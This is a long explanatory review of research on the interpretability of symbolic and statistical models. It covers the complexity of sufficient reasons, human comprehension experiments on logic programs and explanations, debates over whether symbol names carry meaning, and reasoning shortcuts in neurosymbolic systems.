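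Weighted sums are much more difficult to handle, and just two are enough to make these questions hard. As a rough illustration, one perceptron might output yes when a total is at least 1,000, and another when it is at most 1,000. If approval requires a yes from both, the total must be exactly 1,000. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to an exact target is a classic NP-complete problem.

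### Explaining the whole model

All these results concern the reasons for one decision. A *global* sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output for every possible input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that a model has only one irreducible set of this kind, which contains every feature that ever affects the output. A single decision, by contrast, can have an enormous number of irreducible reasons.

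Because there is only one set to find, the search is easier for some models. For decision diagrams, the smallest global reason is fast to compute, although finding the smallest reason for a single decision is NP-complete. For multilayer networks, the global problem is still hard but belongs to a lower complexity class. For perceptrons, reasons for single decisions are fast to find, but the global reason is hard to find. A feature with a tiny weight matters if the other weights can bring the total to just below the cut-off, and checking this is again a problem of hitting an exact target.

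However, the global reason is often useless. In the lender's model it consists of all five facts, because each can change the decision for some applicant. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) therefore required only that the features determine the output with a high enough probability, averaged over many inputs. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, a program can quickly find an irreducible set of such features for any model, including a neural network.

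The corresponding task for a single decision is NP-hard even for one decision tree. One difficulty is that an extra fact can make a probabilistic reason worse. The lender's model approves half of the possible applicants with a steady job, but only three-eighths of those who also have other loans, even though both facts are true of the applicant it approved. Bassan and colleagues proved that an extra fact can't worsen the average over all inputs, so a program can safely discard features one at a time. For this type of explanation, it can therefore be easier to get a guaranteed answer about a large network's general behaviour than about a small tree's decision.

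### Quick to compute, hard to use

Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. It counts the steps a computer takes to find a reason, and a reason found in a few steps may be no use to a person.

Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example with a thousand yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the cut-off is 1,250. If all the features are present, the smallest sufficient reason contains the first feature and any 250 others. This reason is easy to compute, but they cite the psychologist George Miller for the view that people can probably handle no more than about nine features. A reader who accepts a tiny risk of error needs only the first feature, which alone gives the same output with a probability of at least 0.999999.

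They also proved that a program can quickly find such reasons for any perceptron if the probability can be slightly inexact. A bank customer who wants an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants would probably accept one that holds for 94.9997%. For decision trees, the same task is hard even to approximate, so here too the statistical model is easier to explain.

These probabilities assume that each unknown feature is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others, which is rarely true of real features. If the thousand features were symptoms that usually occur together, a patient might well have the first and almost none of the rest, and the short explanation would be much less reliable. Strict sufficient reasons, by contrast, can be longer than necessary because they have to hold for every combination of values, including ones that never occur.

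Even a short reason can explain a model poorly. Suppose a perceptron approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 equally weighted conditions. For an applicant who meets all 20, any 10 of them form a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. A program would find one immediately, but an applicant given that one could reasonably suppose that its 10 conditions were special. The helpful explanation is the rule that any 10 of the 20 conditions are enough.

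A decision tree for this rule needs 352,716 paths. Answering questions about the tree would be fast only relative to that size. Rewriting a neural network as a tree to make it easier to explain has the same problem.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes a similar problem with a tree that has to learn the boundary y = x. Each test compares either x or y with a fixed value, so the tree has to build the diagonal out of small steps. If x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a tree that correctly decides whether x is greater than y needs at least 199 paths. Each path is a readable rule, such as "x is 38 and y is at least 38, so the answer is no". A program could almost instantly find the smallest change to any input that would change the answer. But a person who read all 199 rules might still not notice that the tree was comparing x with y.

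## Do people understand symbolic models better when tested?

The most direct way to find out whether people understand a model is to show it to them and test what they can do with it. In 1988, Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, built this idea into a scale for judging learning programs.

On Michie's scale, a learning program is *weak* if its predictions improve as it gets more data. A *strong* program also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An *ultra-strong* program also teaches what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone.

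Most modern machine learning meets only the weak standard. CORELS meets the strong standard whenever it prints a rule list, even if no one can follow it. The ultra-strong standard depends on the reader, so *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says it "turns explanation into an empirical question". Michie also required the symbolic form, but researchers could give the same test to people who had studied a diagram or a table of weights.

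### A comprehension test for programs

No one reported trying this on a real system for thirty years. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, took their method from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. They defined a program's *comprehensibility* to a group of people as the average accuracy with which those people can classify new cases after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again.

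The programs were in the language Prolog, in which `:-` again means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and". This example follows the sample question that Muggleton and colleagues give, with different names:

```
p(A,B) :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
mother(ann,tom).
father(tom,lucy).

Is p(ann,lucy) true?
```

Ann is Tom's mother, so p1 holds between Ann and Tom. Tom is Lucy's father, so p1 also holds between Tom and Lucy. The first rule then makes p true of Ann and Lucy, so the answer is yes. A reader may notice that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent".

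The relation p1 is an *invented predicate*, one that a learning program adds on its own because it shortens the definition. Defining "great-grandparent" takes three rules with p1 and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 without it, because every chain of mothers and fathers then needs a separate rule.

The first experiment tested whether such shortcuts help people. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a Prolog course. Each student worked through programs for "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", with the relation always called p, and answered seven questions about each. Two of the four programs included the invented predicate. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes in place of people's names. Everyone also had to suggest a meaningful name for p, either before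 or after answering the questions.

Familiar names made the programs easier to understand, and students who worked out what p meant answered more questions correctly. But telling students to name p first did not raise their scores. Perhaps students who can follow a program are better both at working out what p means and at answering the questions, and finding the name does not itself cause the understanding.

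The invented predicate helped much less than Muggleton and colleagues had expected. It made a noticeable difference only for "great-grandparent", and only when the names were unfamiliar and the naming task came last. In that case it added about 1.6 correct answers out of seven, with a p-value of 0.09. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

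Students had the most trouble with "ancestor", although its program is short. Only 32 of the 78 students named it correctly. An ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so the definition refers to itself and a reader has to apply it repeatedly.

### A rule that people could use but not find

For the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an imaginary chemistry, where the task was to work out what made something "exothermic". They gave positive and negative examples to Metagol, a system for *inductive logic programming* (learning logic programs from examples), and it found a correct definition with four rules.

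Of the 43 students, 22 first studied the same examples and tried to find the definition themselves. Thirteen wrote an answer, and one was right. The 21 who had not found the definition then answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a second, equivalent test.

Practice on the first test might explain some of this improvement. But the remaining 21 students, who had seen the rules from the start and taken no earlier test, averaged 4.33, far above the first-test average of 1.76. Guessing would have earned about 2.5 points on the five of the seven questions that asked only whether the relation held, so many students probably left questions unanswered or chose "don't know" on the first test. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a greater willingness to answer, but 5.24 is well above what students could average by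 guessing.

This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning in Michie's sense. The study compared people who had a rule with people who had none and tested no other kind of explanation, so an English sentence with the same content might have worked as well or better. The students also knew Prolog and logic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a patient or loan applicant who has never seen code would understand such a rule.

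### An explanation that made players worse

The same line of research soon produced a case in which a learned rule did harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation with a subtraction:

effect = average score after studying examples and the explanation − average score after studying examples alone

The first three trials, which used noughts and crosses with undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

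Ai and colleagues then disguised the game. In the Island Game, players take turns to claim nine territories spread over three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice this. A logic-learning system called MIPlain had worked out how the first player can win from different positions. Its strategy relies on counting *pairs*, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is still empty:

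- **To win in one move**, complete a line.
- **To win in two**, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **To win in three**, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that when your opponent blocks it you can still win in two.

The main analysis covered two groups of 29 online workers, all with middling scores on a first test. Both groups practised on nine positions and saw which move was right. One group also saw explanations of the moves in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. Everyone then took a second test.

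The group with explanations did better than the other group on positions winnable in two moves (p = 0.028). The groups did not differ on positions winnable in one move, and the scores of the group with explanations fell on positions winnable in three (p = 0.005). All the explanations came from a single symbolic program and used the same few concepts, so being symbolic was not enough to make them useful.

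Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with what they call a *cognitive window*. Their first condition is that the rule must be small enough to learn. They measure this by the number of different programs a learner would have to choose between. If each rule follows one of m templates, has at most j conditions and uses p predicates, the number of programs with n rules is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

For MIPlain, m is 4, and p and j are both 2, so each rule multiplies the number of programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. The strategy for winning in two moves takes two rules, which gives 32² = 1,024 possible programs. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. A player who learns only part of this longer strategy may do worse than one who relies on common sense.

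The other condition is that applying the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. The two-move rule meets this condition because counting pairs saves a player from imagining every possible reply. The one-move rule does not, because players who follow it do what they would have done anyway.

This account is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could take in two rules and a small group of students could take in four. They based these limits on the strategies that participants described in writing during the same experiment, then used the limits to explain the participants' scores. An independent test would involve setting the limits first and using them to predict which explanations will fail. The student group was also far too small to confirm the result, since seven people saw the explanations and two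 did not.

If long rules fail because people can't absorb them all at once, teaching them in parts may help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with *merge sort*, a method that puts a list in order by repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones. The participants had no background in programming. Those who learned to merge before learning to sort understood the material better than those who learned the skills in the opposite order, and some rediscovered the underlying strategy themselves. Those who also saw explanations from a machine-learned program adapted their strategies and sorted better still. How well people understood the program therefore depended partly on the order of the lessons, which is not part of the program.

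### Should a language model write the explanation?

The students in the chemistry experiment read Metagol's rules unchanged, but for the game and sorting experiments, experts had to design templates to turn the learned rules into readable text. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate that step. A logic-learning system first learned a strategy for finding the one faulty part in an electrical circuit. Language models trained on code then described what each piece of the learned program did, and other language models combined these descriptions into an explanation for people without technical knowledge.

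The strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that singles out one part gives about 0.54. Participants chose the first test for each circuit and were scored on how informative it was, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for the best one available. They were then given two problems with the same structure: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

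The analysis covered 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from practice with feedback, 62 also read the explanations from the language models, and 42 instead read short explanations by an expert. The type of explanation made no significant difference to scores on any of the three problems.

Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this group, the expert's explanations improved performance on the circuits compared with practice alone and with the language models' explanations. This finding is tentative because the group was small and the researchers examined several subgroups. The expert's text was also much shorter, so the result may be due to its length rather than who wrote it.

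Language models acting as judges had judged the automated explanations better than the kind of hand-written text that worked in the earlier experiments. They favored depth and detail, which the human learners apparently did not need. The models dated from early 2025, and the much stronger ones that have since replaced them may well write better explanations. The mismatch is still a good reason to test explanations on people.

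### Tables, trees and lists

Other researchers have kept a model's content fixed, or nearly so, and changed its format. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared decision trees and ordinary if-then rules with *decision tables*, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid with the outcome for each. It also tested *oblique* rules, whose conditions are weighted sums, such as "twice the income minus the debt is more than 50". People who used the tables solved problems more accurately, more quickly and with more confidence than people who used any other format, and most preferred them.

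Tables, trees and ordinary rules can all express the same decisions, so this difference comes from the layout. In a table, a reader can find the right entry without following branches or checking whether an earlier rule applies. The oblique rules mix symbolic and numerical parts, so including them doesn't make the experiment a general comparison of symbolic and statistical models.

Rule order also affects how well people understand a model. In a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which Muggleton and colleagues review, some participants received an ordered rule list like the ones CORELS produces, and others received a *decision set*, in which each rule can be applied without checking that earlier rules have failed. The people with decision sets answered questions about the model faster and more accurately. When they had to describe a class in their own words, they were three times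 as accurate and used fewer words. The dependence on earlier rules also makes it hard for a computer to find reasons in a rule list, so the human results agree with the mathematical ones.

The number of operations needed to run a model also matters. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to carry out a model's calculation by hand and to say how its output would change if the input changed slightly. People made more mistakes on both tasks as the number of operations rose. Operations can be counted for both a path through a tree and a weighted sum, so the count can be used to compare models of different types.

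### Convincing rules and usable rules

Many studies ask people which explanation they prefer without checking whether they can use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish the two. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, much as in the Prolog experiments, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but implausible.

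Their study of rule length measured how plausible people found the rules. Across five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgements from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, deaths in traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings. The researchers chose these subjects because people could understand the rules but would not know whether they were true. Workers saw a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases, and said which was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers told them that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct.

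The first experiment produced 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. The table gives the correlation between the difference in length and people's preference, measured by Kendall's τ. τ ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people tended to favour the longer rule.

| Subject | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Mushrooms** | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| **Quality of life** | 0.20 | 0.002 |
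| **Traffic deaths** | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| **Films** | −0.01 | 0.837 |

Shorter rules had no advantage on any subject. But the workers didn't have to classify any mushrooms, so we can't tell from their answers which rules they would have applied more accurately.

Some of the preference for longer rules may come from workers misreading the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually means both groups, not just the people who belong to both. A worker who reads a rule this way will think that extra conditions make it cover more cases, when they actually make it cover fewer. In the second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues admitted only workers who had passed questions designed to catch this mistake. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities, with a correlation of −0.03, but fell only to 0.28 for mushrooms.

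The third experiment told workers how many cases each rule covered and how often it was right. In one pair, the first rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings, and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. The second applied only to English-language films released in 2010, and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. With so few films, chance could easily move the second figure by several points, so the first figure is much more reliable. Across all the pairs, workers tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24) and ignored the number of cases (−0.08). A rule that fits a handful of examples by luck could therefore persuade people more than a well-supported one.

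All of these comparisons are between one symbolic rule and another, and they measure acceptance, as Ye and Johnson did with their auditors.

### Seeing the weights

The largest of these studies used only statistical models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people could see the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same prediction for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

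For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who could see all eight weights of the larger model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. By this measure, people could understand a small statistical model, but seeing the weights of a larger one confused them.

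Seeing the two weights didn't make people follow the model more closely. The model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

More worryingly, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to a bad prediction than people who could not. The last apartment in the first experiment was artificial, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Anyone who could see the weights had the information needed to spot the problem. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

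Later experiments suggest that information overload was the likely cause, with people too busy with the numbers to notice unusual apartments. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, showing the weights did almost no harm to people who also saw a note drawing attention to unusual apartments.

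This weakens one of Rudin's practical arguments, that a visible model helps a judge notice what the calculation has left out. But the participants were not experts. The doctors who questioned the link between asthma and a lower risk of death from pneumonia knew their subject and were examining the model itself, not hurrying through a dozen predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test a rule list or a tree, which might have distracted people just as much.

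### Rules against weights

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts compared rules from a decision tree, a symbolic model, with explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a statistical one. The experts rejected the rules as too short. They preferred the naive Bayes explanations, which listed a weight for every feature of the case and separated the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence against it. These weights are the kind of quantity Minsky called the weight of the evidence.

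The result goes against the usual assumption that rules explain better than numbers. But the experts judged plausibility, and nobody tested whether they could use the weights to diagnose a new patient. The two explanations also differed in length. A tree stops as soon as it has enough information to decide, while naive Bayes uses every feature, including some a doctor would expect to see in a proper diagnosis. Allahyari and Lavesson found a similar effect in 2011 in a study with no statistical models. Their 100 students judged larger trees and rule sets easier to understand than smaller ones when the subject was familiar, and harder when it was unfamiliar.

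A fairer comparison would match a tree and a weighted sum for accuracy and length, then ask people to apply each to new cases. Which one people applied better would probably depend on the task. People could apply the rule that any 10 of 20 conditions are enough far more easily as a sum than as a tree. But Metagol needed only four lines to express the disguised grandparent relation, which no sum over a fixed list of features can express for families of any size.

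## Do the names in a symbolic model mean what they say?

Readers of a rule or diagram rely on its names. The students who studied Prolog programs, for example, did better with the name "mother" than with "q1", although the logic was the same. But a name can be wrong, and a wrong name doesn't change how the model runs.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) argue for readable models in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter. They imagine a bank that uses a machine learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the program is a complicated neural network,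 they write, it may be "nearly impossible" to find out why, but if it uses decision trees or Bayesian networks, an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which directly affect the probabilities of others. It is statistical as well as symbolic, since it calculates with probabilities, but every part of it normally has a name. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes engineers who made a similar distinction, counting rule systems, decision trees and linear models as readable and neural networks as hard to interpret.

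In the mortgage story, the auditor's discovery depends on "address" in the model referring to the applicant's address. It does, because the value comes from a form. The argument is much weaker when a name has no such source.

### A program called UNDERSTAND

The computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked readable names in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". It ridicules three mistakes that McDermott admitted to making himself, according to Ireson-Paine's summary for programmers. One is the *wishful mnemonic*, a name that describes what a programmer wants code to do instead of what it does.

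McDermott argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott advises the researcher to call the loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. Names like G0034 are *gensyms*, meaningless labels that the programming language Lisp generates automatically.

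McDermott applied the same test to networks of labelled links, the kind of structure that Winston's program built for its arches. One such network might record that happiness is a state of mind:

`IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)`

With one gensym, this becomes `IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)`, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky suggests extending the test to all the English names, which leaves something like `G1071(G1072, G1073)`. No reader could tell that this is about happiness, and nothing else in the program connects it with happiness.

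Unlike HAPPINESS, MYCIN's symbols had *grounding*, a connection with the things they were supposed to stand for, but that connection depended on the doctor. Suppose someone replaced "alcoholic" with G0412 throughout MYCIN's rules but left the question on the doctor's screen unchanged. The program would give the same advice, and G0412 would still stand for alcoholism, because a doctor who had read the question and knew the patient would supply its value. If G0412 replaced "alcoholic" in the question too, nobody could answer it.

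### Rain, sprinklers and random strings

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, turned this criticism on modern models in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small Bayesian network of a kind that appears in the work of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of these models:

```
season → rain      → wet path → slippery path
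season → sprinkler → wet path
```

The season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely the sprinkler is to be on. Rain or the sprinkler can make the path wet, and a wet path is slippery.

Suppose that on spring days the probability of rain is 40%, the probability that the sprinkler runs is 20%, and the two are independent. Either one always wets the path, and nothing else does. The probability of a wet path is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Someone who sees a wet path in spring can use the network to calculate that the probability of rain is 0.40/0.52, or about 77%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability drops back to 40%, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

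Now replace the labels with random strings:

```
G1 → G2 → G4 → G5
G1 → G3 → G4
```

The probability of G2 still rises to 77% and falls back to 40%, but nothing in the diagram indicates that G2 is rain. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep. The season affects his room's temperature and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much work he does the next day. With the same numbers, 77% would be the probability that his room had been too hot, given that he slept badly.

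Wentworth concedes that causal models are not meant to connect labels to the world, but he thinks interpretability consists of that connection. If researchers find a neuron that reliably responds to trees, they have learned what it stands for. The equivalent test for a Bayesian network would be to delete its labels and work out from the rest of the system what each node represents. Wentworth sees no reason why this should be easier for a node than for a neuron. He even suggests it is lucky that neural networks have become the most capable systems, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled neuron for one they understand.

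### What remains without the labels

Readers of Wentworth's post replied that the people who write a model decide what its symbols refer to. The value of "season" can come from a calendar, and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. The label then records where the value comes from, and deleting it removes true information about the model.

Wentworth answered that variables in large hand-written programs also stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind. For instance, if someone turns off the water supply, the valve sensor will still indicate that the sprinkler is running. He is right that a human author can't guarantee the meaning of a symbol. But an engineer who knows that the value comes from a valve sensor knows where to look for the fault, and no one knows that much about a typical neuron.

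Another reply was that people can learn a lot by following how a system produces an output, even when they aren't sure what the symbols mean. The network labelled with random strings still shows that G1 affects G5 only through G4. Once G4 is known, learning G1 does not change the probability of G5, whether the network describes slippery paths or productive mornings. Similarly, a programmer might recognise a standard calculation in unlabelled code and replace it with a tested library version without knowing what the data was about.

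Part of this disagreement was over the word "interpretable". One reader imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. He called it interpretable, because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in autumn. Wentworth called it uninterpretable as a tree detector, because it detects green things rather than trees. They agreed about what the code does. But a person could discover that the label was wrong by reading the code, so this example supports the reply more than it supports Wentworth.

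A third group of readers emphasised how little a Bayesian network can do. It uses a known inference algorithm to combine the stated probabilities, as in the rain calculation. If researchers found that a neural network was running this algorithm on some enormous unlabelled diagram, they would regard that as great progress. Someone who builds a Bayesian network knows from the start that it runs this algorithm and can rule out many other things it might have been computing. Wentworth called this a decent argument and accepted part of it.

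### When nobody wrote the model

Wentworth insisted on comparing learned models with other learned models, because people cannot hand-write a system that does what a large neural network does. Some of the replies hold up better than others when the comparison is limited to learned models.

The point about inference still holds, since the algorithm is the same whether a person or a learning program supplied the diagram. But the algorithm constrains only the form of the calculation, not the meaning of the nodes. People can still follow the steps of a learned model, but where the learning program has added its own nodes, the explanation may be something like "the path is probably wet because G2 is high". How useful that is also depends on the number of nodes. One reader thought Wentworth's title was too strong because a symbolic model might need far fewer unlabelled parts than a neural network.

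The reply about human authors holds only for variables that people measured. In the rule "foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous", the condition refers to a column of data that someone filled in by smelling mushrooms, so its meaning is fairly secure even though a program learned the rule. If the program adds a hidden variable, nobody has decided what it means, and any name someone gives it later is a hypothesis. That hypothesis is easy to check for Metagol's invented predicate "parent", which is defined only in terms of mothers and fathers, but a hidden variable fitted to the pixels of photographs has no readable definition.

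### Written rules on top of learned perception

Many researchers try to combine the two kinds of model. In a *neurosymbolic* system, a neural network typically handles raw data such as photographs, and a symbolic part reasons about what the network has found. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks. About 45% of them described such hybrids. These studies reported that the hybrids' reasoning could be traced, but few of the 273 studies tested explanations on people.

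Consider a self-driving car with the rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A neural network looks at the picture from the dashboard camera and outputs a probability for each named *concept*, say 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The rule then gives the probability of stopping. If the two outputs are independent, it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. More generally, a system such as DeepProbLog, which joins neural networks to a probabilistic version of Prolog, computes

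P(action | picture) = sum of P(concepts | picture) over every combination of concepts for which the rules give that action

Because this formula is smooth, engineers can train the network through it. They show the system pictures labeled with the correct action, but they usually don't mark the pedestrians and lights in each picture because that would be expensive. The rules are correct and readable, and the concept names look just as trustworthy as those in MYCIN. But the value of `red_light` is whatever the network has learned to output in that position, not something a person supplies.

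A *concept bottleneck model* has a similar structure, but it learns the final step too. Its first part predicts named concepts, and its second part, usually a weighted sum, uses them to choose a label. Engineers train the first part on pictures in which people have marked the concepts, which should fix what the names mean. The names can still be inaccurate because of *concept leakage*, in which a concept's numerical value carries information unrelated to its name.

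Suppose a model that classifies birds has a concept called "red breast". The concept's value is 0.93 for robins and 0.97 for bullfinches, and the second part of the model has learned to separate the species by that difference. A user who asks for an explanation sees "red breast: yes" for both birds and can't tell how the model distinguished them. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would block this particular leak. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), leakage remains a problem for these models when few examples have concept labels.

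### Right action, wrong reason

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied a failure that rounding would not prevent. The network in the car could learn to output `red_light` whenever there is a pedestrian, and the car would still stop whenever it should. They call this a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the system gets its labels right and follows its rules using concepts that don't match their names.

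If the car stops for a pedestrian and a passenger asks why, the system will report that there was a red light and that the rule requires cars to stop at red lights. This explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning, since the symbol `red_light` was active, the rule applied to it, and each step of the derivation is valid. But a trace can only guarantee what happened inside the system, and the explanation is false about the road because there was no red light.

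The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the same network into an ambulance, with an extra rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on even with pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not protect them either if it relied on the network's own definition of a pedestrian.

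More pictures do not necessarily help. Marconato and colleagues count the possible shortcuts by considering every way in which a network could systematically misread the true situation, and keeping those that never change the label:

number of shortcuts = (number of mappings from true concepts to predicted concepts that give the correct label in every training case) − 1

The 1 is the correct mapping. For the car, the count looks like this:

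| What is on the road | Correct action | Readings that give this action |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | go | 1 (nothing) |
| **Pedestrian only** | stop | 3 (pedestrian, red light or both) |
| **Red light only** | stop | 3 |
| **Both** | stop | 3 |

That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts, even though the training data covers every possible situation. If each of the four situations called for a different action, only the correct mapping would work. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concludes more generally that labels alone cannot identify the correct concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that the problem can occur in any system, not just DeepProbLog, if its rules allow the right label to follow from the wrong concepts and training rewards only the label.

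### How often networks take the shortcut

The formula shows that shortcuts are possible, but a network might still learn the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues tested this with three kinds of neurosymbolic system, including DeepProbLog. One task was to say whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s, and another was to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of bits or digits, and the researchers kept only models that had learned the task almost perfectly. Every model trained on the bits had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of those trained on the digits, depending on the kind of system.

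They then changed the systems to process each bit or digit separately, and the share fell to zero in every case. Counting the mappings shows why this works for the bits. A network that reads all three bits at once has 4⁸ = 65,536 mappings that give correct labels. If one small network reads each bit in turn, any mistake it makes applies to all three. Swapping 0s and 1s would turn an odd number of 1s into an even one, so training would correct it. With two bits, the same swap would leave the answer unchanged and the shortcut would survive.

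Separate processing failed when the training data had gaps. Marconato and colleagues trained systems to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made up of two even digits or two odd ones. A network can then confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right, for instance by reading a 4 and an 8 as a 5 and a 7. One kind of system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and misses.)

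Those tasks were artificial, so the researchers also used DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. This table gives the average F1 scores:

| | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on actions only** | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| **With a penalty for using too few concept values** | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| **With concept labels** | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| **With both** | 68.3 | 61.7 |
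| **Concept bottleneck model with extra unnamed concepts** | 70.8 | 62.1 |

A network of this kind can score about 60 on concepts when its training includes concept labels, so the difficulty of interpreting the pictures does not explain the 39.4. Training on actions alone left the network with much worse concepts than it could have learned. This problem could not be detected from the accuracy of its actions, which was slightly higher than with concept labels.

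The concept bottleneck model in the last row has the best concepts and almost the best actions. However, its final step also uses unnamed concepts, so listing the named ones would not fully explain its decisions.

### Making the names true

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the actions. This can be expensive, and a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of concepts while misidentifying the rest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and nine other strategies. Four of the ten, including concept labels, had been tried on the driving data, and none of the four prevented every shortcut there.

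Some of the others work by making the rules less ambiguous. An engineer could add a rule that red and green lights never appear together, which would make it harder for the network to treat a pedestrian as a red light in a picture that also contains a green light. Nobody can do this for addition, since changing the rules would change the sum, but the same network can learn a second task. In a test with only three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog scored 0 on the digits when it learned only to add them, 37.6 when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8 when it learned both.

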